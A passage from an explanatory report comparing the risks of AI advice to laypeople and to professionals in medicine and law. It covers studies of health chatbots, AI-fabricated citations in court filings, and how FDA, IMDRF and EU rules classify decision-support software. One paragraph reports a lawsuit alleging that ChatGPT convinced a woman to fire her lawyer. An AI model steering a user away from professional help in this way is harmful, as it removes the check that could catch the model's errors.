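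The second loss came from choosing badly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The health workers in Kano had nearly the same difficulty with their model's recommendations. Knowing enough about the case may therefore matter more than being a professional.

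The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Some participants handled errors well by redirecting the conversation, and one held back symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them. Another trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

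When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, the share of relevant conditions identified rose to 60.7%, so a developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem. Real patients might do better or worse than the participants, who were reading about symptoms they did not have. A real patient can check for a stiff neck when answering a chatbot's questions, but may be too frightened to describe their symptoms clearly.

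### Newer models and health chatbots

The three models in the Oxford experiment are now old, and a later study suggests that better questioning can recover some of the missing information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. Four versions interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses, and the fifth let the user lead, as most public chatbots do. A list counted as accurate if its first five entries included the correct diagnosis, and accuracy was about 28% higher on average for the interviewing versions. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations.

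The study could check accuracy only for the minority of users who reported a clinician's diagnosis. It also scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what the user did with it. Someone who receives five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously, and the Oxford participants did worst at that step.

OpenAI launched a health chatbot, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on written cases and reported that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. That was 33 of 64 responses to variations of four cases, all of them either a severe asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

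According to Advisory Board (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test did not reflect normal use, in which people can add details in response to questions. The test made the chatbot pick one of four letters without asking anything. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put the original versions of the same four cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses in the original format and in 50% when they answered in ordinary prose. But every prose answer counted as an error advised seeing someone the same day, which the scoring scale ranked below an emergency. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail in emergencies, though chatbots had trouble with the asthma case in both studies.

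Neither test involved human users, so neither can show whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine. A much larger Chinese trial could show this. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, the trial compares laypeople using DeepSeek with others using a search engine, and also with doctors' decisions. For now, the evidence suggests that chatbots can get better information out of patients, but it does not show that patients have become better at using the answers.

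### Invented cases from people without lawyers

Court records give a partial view of real mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 1,545 entries by June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed the database's American entries up to October 2025 and found 160 that involved people without lawyers and 114 that involved lawyers. About 90% of the law firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. The balance was similar among the 50 decisions that the database listed for January 13 to 26, 2026, of which 30 involved people without lawyers, 18 involved lawyers, one involved a prosecutor and one involved a judge.

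These are counts, not error rates, because nobody knows how many documents each group wrote with AI. If unrepresented litigants filed more than 1.4 times as many AI-assisted documents as lawyers, their rate of detected fabrications up to October 2025 was lower than the lawyers' rate.

The counts do show that professional training and the threat of discipline have not solved the problem. By February 18, 2026, the database listed 239 American cases involving lawyers, according to a court order quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). That is more than double Pfefferkorn's figure from just over four months earlier.

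Courts tend to treat laypeople more gently. In the January sample, they issued warnings in about half of the 30 cases involving unrepresented litigants and in three of the 18 involving lawyers. Some lawyers faced referral to a disciplinary body, which cannot happen to a layperson. But Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that at least 24 unrepresented Americans have had to pay penalties since mid-2023. Charlotin told the outlet that invented citations are often only one reason for a penalty, and that many of these people file abusive lawsuits anyway.

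### The same error in front of both groups

A fair comparison would give laypeople and professionals the same wrong advice on the same cases. The MIT study of mental health emergencies, described earlier, came close. Clinicians and non-experts saw the same biased recommendations, and both groups followed them. But choosing between medical help and the police may require little of the knowledge that helps a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis. None of the other studies described here makes this comparison, so the evidence does not show which group a given medical or legal error misleads more often.

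Laypeople and professionals can be compared only roughly, using results from separate experiments. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 laypeople choose a diagnosis for invented patients and then hear a scripted AI recommendation. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials in which the AI contradicted them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been right on their own gave up the right answer after wrong AI advice in about 35% of cases (confidence interval 22% to 49%). The two figures are compatible, but the lay study did not score diagnoses as correct or incorrect, so some participants may have been right to change their minds.

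There is better evidence that laypeople and professionals judge AI answers differently, which makes a user's satisfaction a weak sign that the advice was sound. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same answers from three models to 30 medical questions that people had posted online. The laypeople rated all three models favourably, while the physicians rated some higher than others. However, the physicians rated accuracy and possible harm, and the laypeople rated trustworthiness and ease of understanding. A larger Google study of 802 adults preparing for a doctor's appointment, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings of the conversations with the AI and the participants'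 own ratings.

### How the two groups' situations differ

Even if both groups were equally likely to believe a wrong answer, the consequences would differ.

| Factor | Layperson with a chatbot | Professional with decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to spot an error | Little relevant training | Training helps, but often not enough |
| Facts supplied | The user's own account, often incomplete | Usually an examination, a record or a court file as well |
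| Second check | Only if the user seeks one | Sometimes a colleague, an opposing lawyer or an appeal |
| Number of users | Tens of millions a day | Far fewer, each deciding about many people |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the user or the user's family | Mostly a patient, client or defendant |
| Likely alternative to AI | A search engine, a guess, a professional or nothing | The professional's own judgement |

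Professionals are less able to catch an error when it looks well supported. Physicians in the false-reliance study resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Laypeople are probably even less able to notice that a citation to a medical journal doesn't support the advice.

Laypeople can supply slanted facts as well as incomplete ones. When a borderline case included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation 13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Most of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable. A relative might sway a doctor too, but a doctor can examine the patient.

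Few laypeople seem to check what a chatbot tells them against another source. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed online workers for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* and found that, of 63 people who got health information from chatbots, 12 had compared it with another source and 30 had followed it. Respondents were less likely to check information from chatbots than information from search engines and health websites, but they were also less likely to act on it.

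### The case that lay use is riskier

A layperson's most dangerous errors are those that prevent a second check. If a chatbot wrongly sends someone to a doctor, the doctor can correct the mistake, and only an appointment is wasted. If it wrongly tells them to stay at home, nobody else may look at the case until they get worse. Users can also prevent a second check themselves by suggesting a harmless explanation to the chatbot. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' participants almost never changed their diagnosis when the AI agreed with them (1.2% of trials), and they became more confident in it. A worried user may therefore stop seeking help if the chatbot agrees with their wrong diagnosis.

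A chatbot may lead someone to dismiss a professional who could check its advice. Bloomberg Government reports that in 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had settled. This risk has no close equivalent for a doctor using a diagnostic tool.

Even rare failures matter when many people use a tool. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites OpenAI figures showing that about 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health advice. If one in 10,000 of them put off urgent care because of a wrong answer, that would be 4,000 people a day.

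### The case that professional use is riskier

A flawed tool in a court or hospital can affect thousands of people who did not choose it and may not know it exists. Kentucky's bail recommendation covered about 90% of defendants, so a badly placed cut-off could have distorted most bail decisions in the state. A chatbot user can ignore the answer, try another model or call a doctor, but a defendant whose judge trusts a faulty score has no comparable option before going to jail.

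Repetition alone does not distinguish professional use of AI from lay use, because a popular chatbot can also give millions of people the same bad advice. Power and consent are stronger grounds for distinguishing them. A professional's decision can bind somebody else, and a professional's signature can make an AI error look like expert judgement. Patients also have less reason to question a diagnosis from their doctor than one from an app.

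Whether lay or professional use is riskier therefore depends on the decision. Lay use looks riskier when the main danger is a missed emergency, because false reassurance can keep the patient away from anyone who would notice the emergency. In bail or policing, professional use looks riskier because the person harmed cannot opt out and a mistake can deprive them of their liberty.

### People with no professional to ask

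Many laypeople who use a chatbot have no realistic way to get a professional's help instead. Pfefferkorn notes that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer. Without a chatbot, someone facing eviction may have to write to the court with no help, and a letter that sets out the facts clearly could be useful even if it contains a wrong citation. Employers' lawyers complain that workers without lawyers use AI to file large volumes of documents, which makes cases longer and settlements more expensive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. Higher settlements benefit workers with good claims, though they may burden the courts' other users.

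Cotte and colleagues found that a specialised symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and encouraged them to use health services more appropriately, according to a summary by Xi (2026) for the website 2 Minute Medicine. A tool built for one task can ask a fixed set of questions and end with a clear recommendation, so the result may not apply to general chatbots. Tan and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot with a structured way of preparing people for appointments did better than one with minimal instructions, although both used the same underlying model.

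The Oxford result is discouraging mainly for people who have a good alternative. Its control group could consult a trusted public website and lived in a country with free medical care. Someone who has neither, or who cannot easily read the available websites, might gain more from a chatbot that explains things in their own language. They would also find it harder to get help if the chatbot was wrong.

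## How do medical device rules treat advice to clinicians and advice to patients?

In the United States, software that recommends a type of allergy medicine can fall outside the medical device rules if it advises doctors, but counts as a device if it gives the same advice to patients. The usual justification is that patients often can't check the advice as a professional could. Other regulators' rules depend less on this difference. An international framework puts some software in a higher risk category when laypeople use it alone, and the EU's main rule for medical software does not distinguish between advice to professionals and advice to patients.

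### The international table

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of national regulators. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a physical device. The document sorts this software by the role of its output and the seriousness of the patient's condition.

Software *informs* care if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering action soon. It *drives* care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by predicting a risk or spotting early signs of disease. It *treats or diagnoses* if someone will act on the output immediately or soon. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. In a serious condition, mistakes can lead to needless procedures or lasting harm, but there is usually time to notice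 them.

| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV, which has the highest potential impact, includes software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth to help a clinician decide is in Category III. Software that scores the risk of stroke or heart disease is in Category II, and software that scores the risk of migraine is in Category I.

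The distinction between driving care and informing it does not match the distinction between predictions and recommendations. Predicting a risk counts as driving care, but listing treatment options counts only as informing it, so a prediction can rank above a list of recommended treatments.

Under the IMDRF framework, a serious condition counts as critical when laypeople use the software without support from specialists. This moves the software up one category, whatever its role. Non-serious conditions get no such increase. One of IMDRF's examples, a calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take, is in Category II, which fits this rule only if those patients have professional support. Without that support, the calculator would be in Category III.

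The category does not depend on how openly the software shows its inputs, although IMDRF recognises that this matters for safety. The categories are not binding, since each country classifies devices under its own law. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds advice on describing software and its risks but leaves the 2014 table in place. It treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use, including the intended user, differ.

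### Four criteria for leaving the US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and must review many of them before they go on sale. In 2016, Congress excluded decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets those criteria. This guidance, issued on January 29, 2026, replaced a version from January 6. It is not binding, but developers use it to judge whether the device rules apply to their software.

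| The software must | Example that meets the criterion | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Uses a single blood glucose result from a laboratory | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Works from symptoms and clinical guidelines | Works from a CT scan |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Ranks arthritis treatments for a doctor | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
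| Let the professional independently review the basis of the advice, so as not to rely mainly on it | Shows which guidelines support each kidney treatment | Sounds an alarm for sepsis |

Software that fails any one criterion is a device. AI that reads mammograms is therefore a device even if a radiologist could easily check its output. A program like Isabel, which gave emergency doctors a list of possible diagnoses, would probably meet the criterion on recommendations but could fail the one on independent review, because emergency doctors may have to act at once.

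### One recommendation instead of a list

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options. It also treated a risk score for a specific disease as too definite to count as a recommendation. Covington, a law firm, points out that developers seemed to need a list even where only one option made clinical sense.

FDA still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails the criterion on recommendations. But it now intends not to enforce the device rules, a policy called enforcement discretion, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. For example, a program may recommend one approved antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

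Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of this change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* states that software that gives a single recommendation can now fall outside the device definition. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, read the change more narrowly. In their view, the software is still a device, but FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The wording of the guidance supports their reading. For now, developers have the same freedom as if the software were not a device, but FDA could withdraw that freedom without a change in the law.

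The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate". It allows a diagnostic program to show one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, but the program itself will often estimate those probabilities. If it wrongly rules out the alternatives, the doctor sees a single wrong diagnosis and no other options that might raise doubt. A list padded with implausible options would not be much better, so the old rule offered limited protection. The harder problem is that the software has to be right for the exception to be applied correctly.

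### Why urgent advice stays under FDA oversight

FDA recommends that developers satisfy the criterion on independent review by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. In one example from the guidance, a program uses a radiologist's written findings to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, it fails the criterion because the doctor can't see which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what most influenced the advice.

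Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion on independent review, however much it discloses. FDA reasons that a professional probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases when people must act fast. Critics had objected that the law does not mention urgency. Covington notes that FDA responded mainly by moving the limit on urgent uses from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review, which left the overall policy unchanged.

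Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. One article is thin support, but the research on emergency work described earlier also supports the concern. An urgent alert that fails the criterion remains under FDA oversight but is not banned. This oversight is reasonable when the doctor has little chance to catch the alert's errors.

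The guidance illustrates the limit with three versions of a heart-risk score. All three use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain.

| Version of the score | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | Oversight |
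| Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours | Oversight |

Suppose the screen shows a 12% risk. If that is a long-term risk, the doctor can reread the record, look up a guideline and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If it is the risk for the next 24 hours, the doctor has to decide now whether to send the patient to hospital, and has less time to use the software's explanation. The inputs and explanation could be identical in both cases, so the software's transparency isn't the reason the rules treat them differently.

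Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA does not say where the line falls between these two cases. In another example, FDA would not enforce the rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, when doctors use it to plan before the operation. But it would regulate software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements, because it considers that use time-critical. The length of the forecast therefore seems to matter less than how soon someone must act on it, so a 90-day forecast could still be time-critical if a surgeon needed it within the hour.

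### The same advice for a patient

The exclusion from the definition of a device covers only advice to health professionals. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets that definition, however well it explains its reasoning.

The distinction between clinicians and patients applies even to advice about drugs that patients can buy without seeing a doctor. The guidance lists software that works out which class of over-the-counter drug is most likely to relieve a patient's seasonal allergies. This software is not a device if it is intended for doctors who can review the basis of its advice, but it would be a device if it gave the same advice directly to patients.

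In practice, FDA may choose not to enforce its rules against the patient's version, because it has separate policies of non-enforcement for some lower-risk software that can cover tools for patients. These policies don't give developers the legal exemption that comes with meeting the four criteria, so developers who rely on them depend on FDA continuing not to enforce the rules. According to Covington, early drafts of the decision support guidance proposed such a policy for certain patient tools, but FDA dropped it from the 2022 version and did not restore it in January 2026. The line between symptom checkers for which FDA does not enforce the rules and patient software that it regulates remains unclear.

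Stricter rules for patient software make sense when a wrong answer could keep someone with chest pain at home, but they are harder to justify for hay fever. The IMDRF framework handles this better because it raises the category for unsupported laypeople only when the condition is serious. Both approaches depend on the manufacturer's intended purpose for its product. Whether device rules apply at all to a chatbot with no stated medical purpose is a separate question.

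### Does a visible basis lead to real review?

The US exemption depends on whether the software is meant to let doctors review its advice. A developer has to make that review possible, but does not have to show that doctors carry it out or that they catch errors when they do. The FDA suggests only that some developers may need usability testing.

The experiments described earlier provide little evidence that showing the reasons for advice leads to careful review. In one, physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation. Showing reasons, which helps software qualify for the exemption, could therefore also make its errors more persuasive.

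A warning about a specific patient is more likely to help a doctor than a description of the training data. The description is the same for every patient, so a busy doctor may read it once or never, while the warning gives a specific reason to doubt the software's advice. In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up for lung disease based on how far the patient walks each day, and tells the doctor how many days of step counts are missing.

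The 2026 guidance moves partly in this direction. Under it, developers should put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overload, and they may summarize how the software works in more general terms. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this because they consider the 2022 disclosure requirements "virtually impossible to meet".

Supporters of the change also argue that the old guidance held back useful products. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports a concern, shared by former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, that developers would limit what their software could do to avoid costly regulation. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the guidance departed from the law Congress had passed, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Martin Makary, the commissioner who announced the 2026 version,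 said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether FDA's changes put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. FDA made the changes without first asking for public comment.

The concern about validation is the stronger objection. A doctor who reviews one case at a time is unlikely to notice a consistent error, such as a score that underestimates risk in women, even if the software explains each result clearly. In its guidance, FDA asks developers to describe their validation studies, but it does not check those studies before doctors start using exempt software.

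### FDA's August discussion paper

FDA has not changed this policy since January, but on August 18, 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper ranks software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, gives some of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information.

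The paper comes closer than the January guidance to addressing how chatbots work. A conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction, so FDA would judge the whole exchange. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. FDA would also count needless emergency department visits as a harm, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone there.

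FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk because patients may be less able to judge an output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency raises a similar question about generalist doctors who use software in a specialist's field. This distinction is useful because the January guidance mostly treats health professionals as one group, and a family doctor may struggle to check advice about a rare cancer.

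None of this is policy yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal guidance could be months or years away, and that FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. FDA received more than 500 comments, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports ranking software on these two scales but wants FDA to keep exempt software out of the framework.

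### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation divides devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Rule 11 puts software in Class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa or IIb, and other software is in Class I.

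An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in Class IIa or above before sale, while manufacturers of Class I software can generally assess their own. Rule 11 has no exemption for advice that a professional can review, and it does not set a different class for advice to patients. Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that the rule has affected most medical software, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions.

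The table applies the three schemes to the heart-risk score. The IMDRF and EU entries are inferences from the general rules, except the IMDRF entry for the long-term score for a doctor, which is IMDRF's own classification.

| Heart-risk score | IMDRF category | United States | EU class under current Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk, for a doctor | II | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | At least IIa |
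| Long-term risk, for a patient without professional support | III | Device, though FDA may choose not to enforce the rules | At least IIa |
| Risk in the next 24 hours, for a doctor | III | Device under FDA oversight | Probably III |

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving some software into lower risk classes. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, software would be in Class I by default unless it informs or drives care in a serious or critical situation. The heart-risk score would probably stay above Class I, while a migraine score could drop into it. The proposal uses IMDRF's terms but is stricter in one respect, because IMDRF puts software that only informs care for a serious condition in its lowest category.

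A Commission official told RAPS that the aim was to match each class to the clinical risk and avoid placing software too high. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position on the wider reform would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members include companies that sell such checks and so have a commercial interest in keeping them. But the warning has some merit for patient apps that move into Class I, because patients could act on the advice without a notified body or a clinician having checked it.

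## When does the EU AI Act treat advice as part of the decision?

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its intended purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses. An exception in Article 6(3), known as the filter, exempts listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Under these rules, software that drafts a ruling is high-risk even though a judge decides the case, but software that only transcribes the hearing is not, even though a wrong transcript could also change the ruling.

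The most detailed interpretation of these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on May 19, 2026. The legal deadline was February 2, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reported in July that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

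### What the list covers

Annex III of the Act lists particular uses of AI in eight areas, including law enforcement and the administration of justice. One entry covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. Others cover systems that estimate a person's risk of offending, and systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch first responders or triage patients.

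Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not take a system off the high-risk list. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid that classification. The person's role may help a provider (the company or body that develops the system) show that the software does only a narrow or preparatory task, but requiring someone to approve the output is not enough to lower the system's risk class. Calling a listed system a "second opinion", as Austria's employment service did with its algorithm, would not change its classification either.

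A tool also has to count as AI, which the Act defines partly by whether the system infers how to produce its output. The Commission notes that a voting-advice questionnaire with fixed scoring would not count as AI. By the same logic, the Public Safety Assessment, which also uses fixed points, might not count if a European court copied it. Judges would see the same kind of score from a machine-learning model, so this exclusion does not reflect a lower risk of misleading them.

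Medical software usually becomes high-risk by another route. Under Article 6(1), AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Medical software that Rule 11 places in Class IIa or above needs such an assessment, and the filter is not available. Moving some medical software into Class I, as proposed, would therefore probably also take it out of the AI Act's high-risk category, unless it did something on the list, such as emergency triage.

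### The four conditions of the filter

A listed system can leave the high-risk category if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the Commission.

| Condition | Can qualify | Cannot qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Labelling those documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the style of a finished ruling | Checking a decision and offering a substantially different one |
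| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Flagging inconsistent benefit decisions for an official to review | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Prepares for an assessment | Showing an official the legal provisions on a benefit | Recommending a result or evaluating the case |

A system that looks for patterns may lead an official to change a finished decision only after a person has properly reviewed the case again. The Commission wants that review to be "meaningful and comprehensive" and to cover both the software's finding and the evidence behind the original decision.

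The condition on preparatory tasks matters most for decision support, since a provider could claim that almost any advisory system only prepares a human decision. The Commission rejects that claim for any system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. Only general input, such as background information on the law, can count as preparatory. A risk score evaluates a case, so a provider cannot meet the condition by offering a prediction without a recommendation. The difference between a prediction and a recommendation can still matter to the person deciding, as it did in the MIT study of mental health emergencies.

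The condition on completed work favours software that people consult after deciding. In one example, an exempt tool compares a judge's draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft does not address. The tool would lose its exemption if it suggested the answers. Deciding first reduced overreliance in some experiments, so the Act gives developers a useful incentive, but deciding first won't help when the judge and the software overlook the same fact.

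A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling, a term the Act takes from data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if the system draws no conclusions about them. According to the Commission, a reoffending score for a criminal court always involves profiling, so the system that produces it stays high-risk however little weight the judge gives the score. The Act bans systems that predict offending from profiling alone, with no verifiable facts linking the person to a crime.

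Providers also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts that look harmless separately. The Commission describes a tool for judges who handle many similar cases. The tool groups cases by their facts, finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the ruling. Grouping cases could qualify as a preparatory task if the software did nothing else, but the whole tool is high-risk because its combined output may influence the ruling.

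### Drafting a ruling or searching for one

The Commission gives a long list of examples for courts.

| Tool for a court | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a ruling, even in a small claim | High-risk | It applies the law to the facts |
| Analyses the facts and selects relevant precedents | High-risk | It interprets the facts and the law |
| Sorts new claims into types, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt under the filter | The task is narrow and preparatory |
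| Sorts claims and recommends whether to admit them | High-risk | It makes a substantive assessment |
| Searches for cases by keyword or area of law | Not on the list | It only retrieves documents |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not on the list | It organises facts without evaluating them |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not on the list | It records speech without analysing it |

The Act treats software as high-risk when a judge enters the facts of a case and asks which precedents apply, but not when the judge searches a database for a term such as "attempted homicide". This distinction is sensible because judges who choose their own search terms have some idea of what they might have missed. When software chooses the precedents, the judge has little reason to look for a relevant case that it left out.

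The examples are less consistent about summaries. Software that picks out the key arguments from a hearing transcript could be high-risk. But a public case-law database can use AI to summarise published decisions and remain exempt, because the Commission considers that a narrow procedural task. The difference may be that the database summary is less directly connected to the pending case. It could still mislead a judge who relied on it without reading the full decision.

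The entry on courts also leaves out tools for lawyers, because the parties do not act on the court's behalf. The high-risk rules would therefore not address false citations in lawyers' filings. The rules could cover some public chatbots that judges' staff use, since the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

### A listening assistant, a transcript and a map

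For emergency services, the Commission again separates software that assesses a situation from software that passes on facts about it.

| Tool for an emergency service | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify the call | High-risk |
| Alerts the call-taker to an urgent call waiting in the queue | High-risk |
| Recommends where to send crews during a wildfire | High-risk |
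| Maps casualties and shows details such as their body temperature | Exempt under the filter |
| Interprets flood or wildfire data before an emergency to help commanders place crews | Exempt under the filter |
| Transcribes poor-quality calls and identifies keywords | Not on the list |
| Forecasts possible disasters with no link to dispatch | Not on the list |

The listening assistant is nearly identical to the Copenhagen software, whose alerts had no significant effect on dispatchers. Such a system would still be high-risk, because its legal classification depends on its purpose rather than on how much it changes decisions in practice. The Commission adds that there is no separate assessment of a system's risk once it meets one of the filter's conditions.

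The transcription tool is harder to classify than the table implies. The Commission leaves it off the high-risk list because identifying keywords helps the call-taker evaluate a call but does not evaluate or classify it. Yet the high-risk assistant also detects keywords, and a transcript that shows "chest pain" in bold in effect marks those words as the most important. Two companies could sell almost the same screen and be placed in different categories because one describes its product as transcription and the other as decision support.

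In its discussion of law enforcement, the Commission says that software for detecting weapons or gunshots would not generally be high-risk. It explains that gunshot detectors work on sounds, not people. A system like Omnilert, the gun detector used in Baltimore County's schools, could therefore not count as high-risk in Europe. The entry on emergency dispatch might still cover it, because the Commission applies that entry to alert systems whose specific purpose is to decide when or where to send first responders. The Commission does not explain in the draft how the two passages fit together.

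### Errors in outputs that evaluate nothing

The Commission accepts that mistakes in a court transcript may affect fundamental rights, but says this alone does not make transcription software high-risk. This fits a test based on intended purpose, but it leaves out errors that change the facts before they reach a professional. A judge who reads a faulty transcript weeks after the hearing may not notice anything wrong with it.

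Emergency calls are harder to transcribe than hearings. At the 16% word error rate of the French system described earlier, a six-word address would be transcribed correctly only about 35% of the time (0.84^6) if errors were independent. This figure is rough because real errors tend to cluster, and the call-taker may have heard the address correctly. But if a dispatcher or ambulance crew sees only the text, the ambulance could go to the wrong street.

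If a drone fails to detect someone under rubble, the casualty map shows that area as empty, and a commander may send nobody to search it. The software fits the Commission's description of a factual tool because it has evaluated no one, but it can still lead the commander into an omission error.

There are still good reasons to regulate evaluations more strictly than records. Almost all courthouse software affects what somebody reads, and a rule that covered all of it would be expensive and hard to enforce. Transcripts are also easier to check, because a lawyer who doubts a line can play the recording, while a risk score has no comparable original.

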